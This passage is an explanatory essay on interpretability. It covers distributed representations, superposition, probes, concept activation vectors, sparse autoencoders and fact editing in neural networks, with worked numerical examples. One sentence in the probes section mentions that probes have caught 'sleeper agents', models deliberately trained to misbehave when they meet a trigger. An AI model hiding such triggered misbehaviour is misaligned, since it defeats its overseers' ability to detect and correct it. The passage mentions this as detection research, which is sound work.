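- **Patterns.** A pattern of activity over several units codes the concept. In network B, "cat face" is the pattern in which *u* is on and *v* is off.
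- **Directions and curves.** Activation space has one axis for each unit in a layer, so the layer's activity for one input is a point in it. A concept may correspond to a direction in this space, such as *u* − *v* in network B, or to a curve or surface.
- **Shared weights.** One set of weights stores many items, and each weight helps to store several of them.
- **No carrier.** The network has the concept, but no part of it carries the concept, not even a complicated combination of units or weights.

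Freiesleben denies only that single units represent human concepts, so a pattern over two units is enough for his third option. The view that no specific part of a network carries a concept conflicts with his definition, which requires some part of the model to represent the concept. The whole network would be the only part left, and removing it would remove every concept at once.

### Distributed representations

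Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local and distributed representations in networks. In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units codes each item, and each unit helps to code many items. Hinton and his colleagues thought distributed representations were compatible with concepts and could implement existing psychological theories, such as semantic networks, in which labelled nodes stand for things like "dog" and links connect them.

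Their account of memory, which draws on earlier work such as models from the 1970s, is a clear statement of the shared-weights view. A pattern exists in the network only while it is active. The weights allow the network to recreate it, but each weight contributes to many patterns, so no memory has its own location in the network.

Shared units also make a network generalise. Suppose the pattern for chimpanzees has six active units, four of which are also active for all other apes. The network learns that chimpanzees like onions by raising the weight from each active unit to a "likes onions" output by 0.1. The output rises by 0.6 for chimpanzees and by 0.4 for gorillas. It does not change for parrots, which share none of these units. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weights from the four shared units fall, and liking onions becomes specific to chimpanzees.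 With one unit per animal, learning about chimpanzees would not change the output for gorillas unless the designer added another mechanism.

Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a circular zone of a page. Doubling the radius of the zones makes each unit less specific, but it puts every position in more zones, and the combination of active units identifies the position. A line across the page then crosses twice as many zone boundaries, so the code distinguishes twice as many positions along it. For features with six parameters, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. The scheme fails if many dots appear at once, because most zones then contain several dots.

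In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder concluded that such schemes have superposition in common, meaning that the network uses the same units or weights, to some degree, to represent several items at once. Using many units for one item is not enough to make a representation distributed. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives the example of a mental image, which may extend over a large area of the brain without being distributed in the sense that interests neural network researchers. Van Gelder also argued that superposed schemes are incompatible with symbolic ones as cognitive scientists usually define them, a stronger claim than Hinton and colleagues made.

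### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a drastic conclusion from this kind of storage. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour. Henry, for example, can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the hotel is closed, his belief that the train is not running, or both. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used.

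They then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. Each answer depends on many weights that also affect other answers, so they concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one particular sentence played a role in an answer. They also trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and found that it differed from the first in many places rather than in one identifiable spot. They argued that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they took no position on whether it does.

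Their choice of input codes weakens the example. Each property is a string of eight zeros and ones, which switch eight input units off or on:

| Property | Code | Units on | True of, in the training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | dogs, cats |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | dogs |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | dogs, cats |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | fish |
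| fins | 00001100 | 2 | fish |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | fish |
| eggs (added later) | 11001000 | 3 | fish |

A network can judge all seventeen sentences correctly with one rule: properties with up to three units on belong to fish, and properties with more belong to dogs and cats. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", two new sentences that the network judged correctly. The network may not have learned this rule, but if it did, it had one general belief instead of sixteen, and there is no reason to expect sixteen separate parts in it. The differences between the two networks also prove little by themselves, because networks that start from different random weights usually differ throughout even when they learn the same thing.

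One reply is that beliefs are found in the activations instead of the weights. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each sentence produces its own set of four values, or point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answer that an activation pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas a belief can last for years. They add that a person has many beliefs at once, but a network has only one pattern at a time. One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They reply that dispositions that depend on the same weights are inseparable, so one cannot contribute to an inference without the others.

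Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, suggests that a network's learning history and weights may explain long-standing beliefs, while its current activation pattern may explain the belief at work now. Egan mainly objects that Ramsey and colleagues assume, without argument, that only a separate part can be a cause. But geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct cause of the disease, although the gene's chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, present a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in it, although the network stores each one in a distributed way. Such a model is a counterexample only if the same features are both distributed and discrete.

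Appealing to activations is a better reply for concepts than for beliefs. A network can have the concept *dog* if its weights reliably produce the right activation pattern whenever dogs are relevant, even if the pattern disappears afterward. A single pattern can also contain several concepts if each adds a vector in its own direction.

Stich himself later doubted the last step of the argument. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he points out that even if common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs, it does not follow that there are no beliefs. Likewise, a network that does not store concepts in the way people expected may still store them in some other way.

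### Five features in two dimensions

If each concept adds its own direction, a layer with *n* units has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more than *n* features in *n* units, as long as the features are rarely present together.

In their simplest example, a network has to squeeze five features into two hidden units and then recover them. Feature *j* has the direction *Wⱼ*, which one can draw as an arrow in a plane. The hidden activity *h* is the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, each multiplied by the feature's value. The network recovers feature *j* with the formula

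*x*′*ⱼ* = max(0, *Wⱼ* · *h* + *bⱼ*)

where *Wⱼ* · *h* measures how far *h* points along the arrow and *bⱼ* is a constant. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

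The pentagon's arrows are 72° apart. If each has length 1, the product of two neighbouring arrows is cos 72° = 0.31, and for two arrows that are not neighbours it is cos 144° = −0.81. So when only feature 1 is present, features 2 and 5 also give a reading of 0.31. This false reading is the interference. Setting the constant to −0.31 removes it:

| Features present | *Wⱼ* · *h* for features 1 to 5 | Recovered values |
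|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features that are present and wrongly detects feature 2. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs, so such errors are rare. If each were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81% of inputs.

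The pentagon works better than dropping three features only because the network turns negative readings into zero. Suppose all five features are equally important, there is no constant, and we sum the squared errors over the five cases in which exactly one feature is present. Dropping three features gives a total error of 3. The pentagon gives 7.5 if negative readings are kept, but 0.95 if they become zero. Turning negative readings into zero also explains why pairs of opposite arrows appear before the pentagon. When one feature of such a pair is present, the other gives a reading of −1, which becomes zero, so the two do not interfere unless both are present.

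Neither hidden unit represents a single feature, since one responds to all five and the other to four. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions are not independent. If a researcher removes the part of the activity that lies along feature 1's direction, the recovered value of feature 3 falls from 0.69 to 0.04. A removal experiment can therefore damage a concept the researcher did not mean to change.

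Elhage and colleagues designed the features and trained the network to recover them, and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Recent evidence that many units have one main function suggests that language models mix unrelated features in single units less than researchers had assumed. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, such as in the shorter lists of numbers that a transformer's layers pass on, where single numbers have no special role.

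Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates superposition from another idea that people call by the same name. Suppose a network has to code objects with four possible colours and four possible shapes:

- With one unit for each coloured shape, it needs 16 units.
- With one unit for each colour and one for each shape, it needs eight, and a red square activates two of them. Olah calls this composition.
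- With an arbitrary on-off pattern for each coloured shape, it needs only four, since four units have 16 patterns. This is superposition in its most extreme form.

Composition and superposition both use the same limited set of activation patterns. If four features can combine freely, they use up all 16 patterns of four on-off units. If every coloured shape has its own arbitrary pattern, most colours and shapes have no direction of their own, and whatever the network learns about red squares need not carry over to red circles. Hinton and colleagues had praised distributed representations for both generalisation and efficient use of units, but Olah argues that a network has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

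### Directions and curves

If a concept has a direction, researchers should be able to change the concept by moving the network's activity along that direction, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Goodfire, researchers usually do this for a concept such as truth by averaging the activations for several true statements, subtracting the average for similar false ones, and adding the difference to the model's activity. This works reliably only if the model represents truth along a straight line. Otherwise, the change may have no effect or make the output incoherent.

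Language models represent the months of the year on a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle with January opposite July, a straight path from January to July would go through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. A path along the circle would instead pass through February, March and the other months in order. Goodfire found a similar problem in its model of a car in a valley. The car moved smoothly only when the activity followed the curve that represents the car's position. Moving the activity in a straight line between two positions garbled the picture, and some straight lines crossed the curve at another point, which made the car suddenly jump there.

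Looking for straight directions can also hide a concept. Goodfire found a curve in a language model's activity that orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door", through "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". An automatic method that describes activity as a sum of learned directions broke this curve into 23 pieces. Their labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and the names of parties in legal opinions, but none mentions rhyme. Each label may be accurate for its piece, but the concept appears only in the whole curve. To show that the model uses the curve to rhyme, researchers would have to move the activity along it, as they did in the car experiment, and see whether the model's choice of rhymes changes.

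The curves are evidence for concepts that no single unit or direction represents. They are also evidence against the view that nothing specific in the network represents such concepts, at least for the position of the car, because a definite shape in activation space represents that position.

### Editing a fact in the wrong place

Work on factual knowledge tests whether a network keeps an item in a definite place. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model assigns a high probability to "Seattle". Causal tracing tries to find where the model gets this from:

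1. Researchers add random noise to the model's input for "The Space Needle". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
2. They run the model on the noisy input again, but copy in the activity of a few neighbouring layers from the run without noise.
3. If this restores the answer, the copied activity contains the information.

Earlier researchers had traced facts, on average, to the early and middle layers, and designed a method called ROME to edit them there. ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the tracing shows where to edit. If it does, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts traced to that layer. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, got right.

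The tracing result did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where the editing method ROME is usually applied, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, yet editing those layers still changed the facts.

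Tracing may have failed to predict editing success partly because success varied so little. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other editing methods, measures, models and data. When they designed a version of the editing task that closely matches the tracing procedure, tracing did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

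The result does not show that the model stores its facts everywhere, because an edit can succeed in a place where the network does not store the item. In network A, only *h* detects cat faces, but one can make the network stop recognising them by changing the weights into *h*, changing the weight from *h* to the output, or adding a new unit that cancels *h*. Researchers often try to confirm that they have found a concept by changing the network at the suspected place and checking whether its behaviour changes. This test is not enough, because they also have to show that the same change does not work equally well elsewhere.

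### Parts that stand in for one another

Removal experiments have the opposite problem, because a network may compensate for the missing part. Suppose a later layer of network A contains an additional unit

*k* = max(0, *e* + *w* − 1 − *h*)

and the output is 0.1 + 0.8(*h* + *k*). As long as *h* works normally, *k* is always zero. If a researcher switches off *h*, *k* takes exactly the values that *h* had, and the output stays the same. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It differs from the two identical copies of *h* described earlier, because those are active all the time, whereas the substitute becomes active only after the damage.

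Stich raised the same difficulty about beliefs. The philosopher Andy Clark had proposed that even in a network with shared weights, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich replied that Clouseau might infer from his belief about the train that the butler is lying, but without this belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no role.

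In a network, a researcher can avoid this problem by switching off *h* while holding *k* at its normal value of zero. The output for a cat face then falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which shows what *h* contributes when the network is intact. Without this precaution, someone who switches off units one at a time and sees no change might conclude that the concept is spread across the whole network, although a single unit carries it in every normal run.

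Selective deficits after damage are not simple proof that a network stores information locally. LibreTexts describes how the psychologist Martha Farah damaged parts of distributed networks and produced the kind of selective deficits that neuroscientists usually take as a sign that one brain region does one job. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone objected in 2005 that nobody had checked whether the networks were really distributed inside. They trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and then removed the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage. They needed to know both what each unit did and what happened when it was removed to find this relationship.

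### Testing the no-carrier view

The no-carrier view is hard to test because it depends on what counts as a "part" of a network. Suppose a part can be any set of states of a layer, however complicated. In a network whose layers each receive input only from the one before, the input can affect the output only through the states of each layer. If the output distinguishes cats from everything else, every layer must have different states for cats than for other things, and the set of states that occur for cats carries the concept. In this broad sense, a network cannot treat cats as a distinct kind without a carrier. Conversely, if a layer has the same state for two inputs, the output must also be the same, as in Network D for "both on" and "both off".

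If instead only simple things count as parts, such as units, small groups of units, directions and smooth curves, then the no-carrier view says that the concept's carrier is too irregular to match any of them. Finding a simple carrier for a concept refutes the view for that concept, but failing to find one only weakly supports it, because there may be a kind of carrier that nobody has looked for. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out a hidden system of separate codes for the sentences in their own network, though they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

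If we don't know what in a network carries a concept, only the network's behaviour can show that it has the concept. On inputs like the training data, a network that estimates P(Y|X) well behaves the same with or without the concept, so the evidence has to come from other situations.

**Reuse on new tasks.** Suppose we train a classifier to give the new label "dax" to five ginger cats. If it has the concept *cat*, it should extend the label to black cats but not to foxes. The network's existing probabilities do not determine what it will learn from the five pictures. Lehman and Stanley found that two networks that compute the absolute value of a number equally well can respond very differently to further training. The test is more informative for concepts the network has no label for, such as whiskers, because a network with a "cat" label could attach "dax" to its output for "cat". Engineers'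 success in adapting trained networks to new tasks is weaker evidence, because it shows that something carries over but not which concept.

**Combination with other concepts.** Suppose a network has seen purple circles and green squares but never a purple square. If it gives every coloured shape an arbitrary pattern, there is no reason to expect it to handle purple squares correctly. If it does handle them correctly, that suggests something inside the network is common to all purple things, which would be evidence against the no-carrier view. This evidence is not conclusive, because a system can sometimes label new combinations correctly without building them from parts.

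Another test is whether a model's answers change consistently when researchers alter its internal state. If they change the state from Texas to California, the answers about the capital, the governor and the neighbouring states should all change, while answers about Florida stay the same. Hase and colleagues use a small version of this test to measure edits to a model. After an edit to a fact about Paris, the model should give the new answer to reworded questions, but its answers about Marseille should not change. If a network held many unrelated estimates, one answer might change without the others. If changing one part of the network produces all the right changes and no others, that part is a good candidate for the carrier of the concept. The test can support the views that patterns, directions or curves carry a concept, but it can only count against the view that concepts have no carrier.

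The strongest evidence for the no-carrier view would be a concept that a network reliably reuses and combines, but that researchers repeatedly fail to change consistently by altering any part they can describe. Anyone who thinks networks represent only conditional probabilities would have to explain the reuse, because the probabilities for the old task do not determine how a network learns a new one. They could answer that a tendency to learn in a certain way is not a representation. The two sides would then agree about everything the network does, and disagree about whether "concept" applies to an ability or only to something inside the network that produces it.

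## What concept-finding methods can show

Researchers have to find something inside a network before they can settle whether it produces an ability. To find it, they use concept-finding methods, which link part of a network's internal activity to a human concept. Activation maximisation and network dissection do this for one unit at a time. Most current methods use the activity of a whole layer, and many of them estimate conditional probabilities, which is what the sceptics say the network itself does.

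### Information that survives

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of an image classifier represents whiskers. She asks people to label 1,000 pictures as showing whiskers or not, runs the pictures through the network and records the layer's activations. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If she uses a cross-entropy loss, the small classifier's output approximates P(whiskers | activations).

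Suppose this classifier is right about 98% of new pictures. The people who labelled the pictures saw only pixels, so the pixels already determined the labels, and the layer computed its activations from the same pixels. The 98% accuracy may show only that the activations kept information about whiskers that was in the pixels.

A layer is deterministic (the same input always gives the same activations), so its activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does. If every input gives different activations, they contain exactly as much, because one could in principle work out the input from them. P(C | activations) then equals P(C | input) for every concept C, including concepts irrelevant to the task, such as whether a picture has an even number of dark pixels.

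Even an untrained unit can hold information in a form that is easy to read out. Suppose a unit receives ears *e* and whiskers *w* with random weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Its activation is 0 for a picture with neither feature, 0.3 for ears only, 0.5 for whiskers only and 0.8 for both, so a threshold of 0.4 picks out exactly the pictures with whiskers. Like the idle whisker unit added to network A, this unit need not affect the output.

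Real networks start out in much the same condition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly gives every input its own activations in every layer, if one ignores rounding. Training can discard information, as network D does when it gives "both on" and "both off" the same activations, but the prediction loss does not penalise a network for keeping information it never uses.

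To show that a network represents a concept, a method that reads the concept off a layer must also show that the network's own processing made it readable, or that the network's predictions depend on it.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier, like the whisker classifier above, that researchers train on a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold, so it can read only information that lies along a direction. A probe with hidden units can combine activations in more complicated ways, so the probe, rather than the network, may be computing the concept.

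*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a way to test whether a probe can do well just by memorising. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. The probes had to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

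| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large one can learn almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% score is little evidence about ELMo. On another task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one.

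Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word, which helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what the random-tag control measures. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain the answer even when the labels are random. A random tag is a fixed function of the word, so a layer that records the word also contains the tag, in the same sense that an injective layer contains everything in its input.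 The control therefore measures how hard it is to extract the tag, which depends on the layer as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

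Control tasks help to show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network's representations or from the probe's own training, but they cannot show that the network uses the information. The idle whisker unit would pass any control task, since a linear probe can read it perfectly with a single weight. Of the two conditions for representing a concept, a probe provides evidence about coactivation but not about functional role.

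For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, finding information in a model is enough, whether or not the model acts on it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) mention in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers have used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models that other researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector adds a test of whether the concept matters to the output. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2018. It has four steps:

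1. The researcher collects pictures that show the concept, say stripes, and pictures that do not.
2. She runs them through the trained network and records the activations of one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The boundary it draws in activation space is flat, and the arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the pictures with stripes, is the concept activation vector.
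4. She takes a picture of, say, a zebra and calculates how the network's score for "zebra" changes when the layer's activity moves a little way along the vector.

The calculation needs the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each unit's activation rises. Suppose the layer has two units, the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (1, −0.5). Raising the first unit raises the score by the same amount, and raising the second lowers the score by half as much. The sensitivity to stripes is

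0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2

so moving the activity by 0.1 along the vector raises the zebra score by about 0.02. The gradient varies from picture to picture, and researchers usually repeat the calculation for many zebras and report the share with a positive sensitivity.

Unlike a probe, this method shows that the whisker unit is idle. If the vector points along that unit alone, the sensitivity is zero, because the output does not depend on it. Freiesleben reports that Kim and colleagues found one classifier that relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines and another that associated aprons with women.

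The method's weak point is the set of pictures used to define the concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a concept set for *basketball* in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. The vector may then represent the colour orange. Suppose one unit is 1 for orange things and another is 1 for things with the seams of a basketball. Every basketball in the set has the activations (1, 1) and every other picture has (0, 0), so the best separator gives both units equal weight, and the vector is about (0.71, 0.71). If the network recognises the fruit only by its colour, the gradient for that class is (1, 0). Its sensitivity to "basketball" is then 0.71, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network uses the concept of a basketball to recognise oranges.

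More varied pictures fix this particular mistake. With some brown basketballs and some pumpkins in the set, only the seams separate the two groups, the vector becomes (0, 1), and the sensitivity of the fruit falls to zero. But the researcher has to think of colour first. Nobody would know which pictures to add for a cue that people do not notice, such as a texture.

For the same reason the method cannot look for concepts that people do not have, since somebody has to supply the examples.

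### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need no examples of a concept. They are the most common kind of second network that researchers train to re-express a layer's activity as a sum of learned features. For an activity *x*, the autoencoder calculates a strength *zⱼ* for each feature, which is zero or positive, and rebuilds the activity from the features' directions *dⱼ*, each of length 1:

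*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*

It has many more features than the layer has units, often 32 times as many. Training minimises

(squared distance between *x* and *x̂*) + *λ* · (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*)

where the constant *λ* sets the price of using features. Suppose a layer of two units often has the activity (3, 4). An autoencoder with one feature for each unit rebuilds it exactly with the strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. An autoencoder with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, with a single strength of 5. At *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so training favours the single feature. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

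Researchers label the features afterwards. In a typical procedure, a language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature, half of which do. In early work, researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal terms. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet also came from a sparse autoencoder.

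The objective depends only on the layer's activity. It doesn't use human labels, which removes the basketball problem, but it doesn't use the network's output either. An autoencoder will therefore find a direction that describes the activity efficiently, whether the network computed that direction, uses it, or only passed it on from the text.

### Random weights and random features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same typical size. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every word, so that a repeated word had a different code each time. They then had a language model describe 100 features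 from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and only the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. A network that has learned nothing about language can thus yield features with good descriptions. One possible reason is that text consists of many rare items, only a few of which occur at a time, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

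But features from later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained networks than in the random ones, where they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues treat this variety as a rough sign of abstraction, which the usual scores don't capture. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

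Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In their main control, every feature's direction started out random and had to stay within about 37° of where it started. On Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, this autoencoder came close to a fully trained one:

| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random |
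|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a single feature that detects a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test swaps features between, say, Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

These controls are less random than they sound. A direction 37° away from a random one can have a random component of 0.8 and a learned component of 0.6. That much learning may be plenty in a layer with 2,304 units, where a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and the share of the activity's variation that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Training the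 directions therefore helps, but the scores for descriptions can't establish that it has found the network's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activity. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

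### Different seeds, different features

If an autoencoder uncovers the network's own features, training it twice should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then pairing each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the paired directions were within about 46° of each other, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that rebuild the network's activity.

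By this standard, two autoencoders with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, but across nine runs, about 35% of one run's features appeared in no other run. Many of these unshared features had clear descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

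Later results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though their autoencoders were smaller and their matching rule more lenient than in the earlier work. Most features came back nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features had a far larger effect than removing unstable ones. Removing even four times as many unstable features barely changed how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activity or how well the model predicted the next token.

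The unstable features pointed in new directions on every run, but together they covered the same region of activation space. This is the problem of the ball whose size and brightness vary independently, where many pairs of axes describe the same plane and each run seems to find a different pair. In such a region, a run reliably finds only the plane.

The share of features that are stable across random seeds depends on how many features the researcher lets the autoencoder use at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 at a time, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. The number of concepts in a language model presumably does not depend on this setting. A feature that appears in many runs is a better candidate for something the model itself has than one that appears in few.

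### Comparison with simpler tools

Another test is whether the features are useful for anything that simpler methods can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used the layer's raw activity and others used up to 128 autoencoder features. For each task, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data, then tested whether including autoencoder probes among the options improved results on new data.

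The selection procedure chose autoencoder probes in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them made the average result slightly worse. The researchers had expected them to help where training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, because a probe that starts from concepts should need less evidence than one that starts from raw activity, but they found no advantage there either. When the test data differed from the training data, for example because the sentences were in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than plain ones.

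*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model, which means changing its activity so that a concept appears in its answers. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that praised the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the question scored zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods used the difference between the model's average activity with the concept and without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of autoencoder features.

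Those descriptions may be part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the features, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. The autoencoders had apparently learned useful features, but finding them required the human labels that the method was supposed to do without.

A feature can be real even if a simpler tool outperforms it, just as a correct description of how an engine works need not help anyone drive. But the comparisons do remove one argument that the features must match our concepts, namely that they help so much with tasks involving those concepts.

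### Changing the activity

The best way for researchers to test whether a network uses the information found in its activity is to change that activity and see whether the output changes. If the information is present but unused, editing it should leave the output the same.

The best-known case is a model that plays Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. They then trained probes that could identify from the model's activity which squares were empty, black or white.

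On its own, this probe result is open to the usual objection, since the list of moves determines the board. So the researchers edited the model's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to the moves legal on the edited board. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the model could not have memorised.

The probes in that experiment were not linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites the Othello model as a case of non-linear representation, but also points to a dissenting result by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that linear probes work too if they look for whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, instead of its colour. The model does keep track of the board, but in terms that the first researchers hadn't probed for.

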